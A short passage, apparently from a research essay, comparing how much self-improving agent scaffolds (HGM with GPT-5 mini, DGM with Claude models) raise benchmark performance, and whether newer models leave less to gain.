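Newer models may also leave a loop less to improve. HGM's largest run started from a shell-only agent with GPT-5 mini and gained 0.34 in log-odds over 8,000 tests, a quarter of DGM's gain with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But DGM's scaffold helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet more than it had helped Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the benefit does not always shrink. Researchers would have to run the same loop from the same scaffold with a series of models to settle the question.
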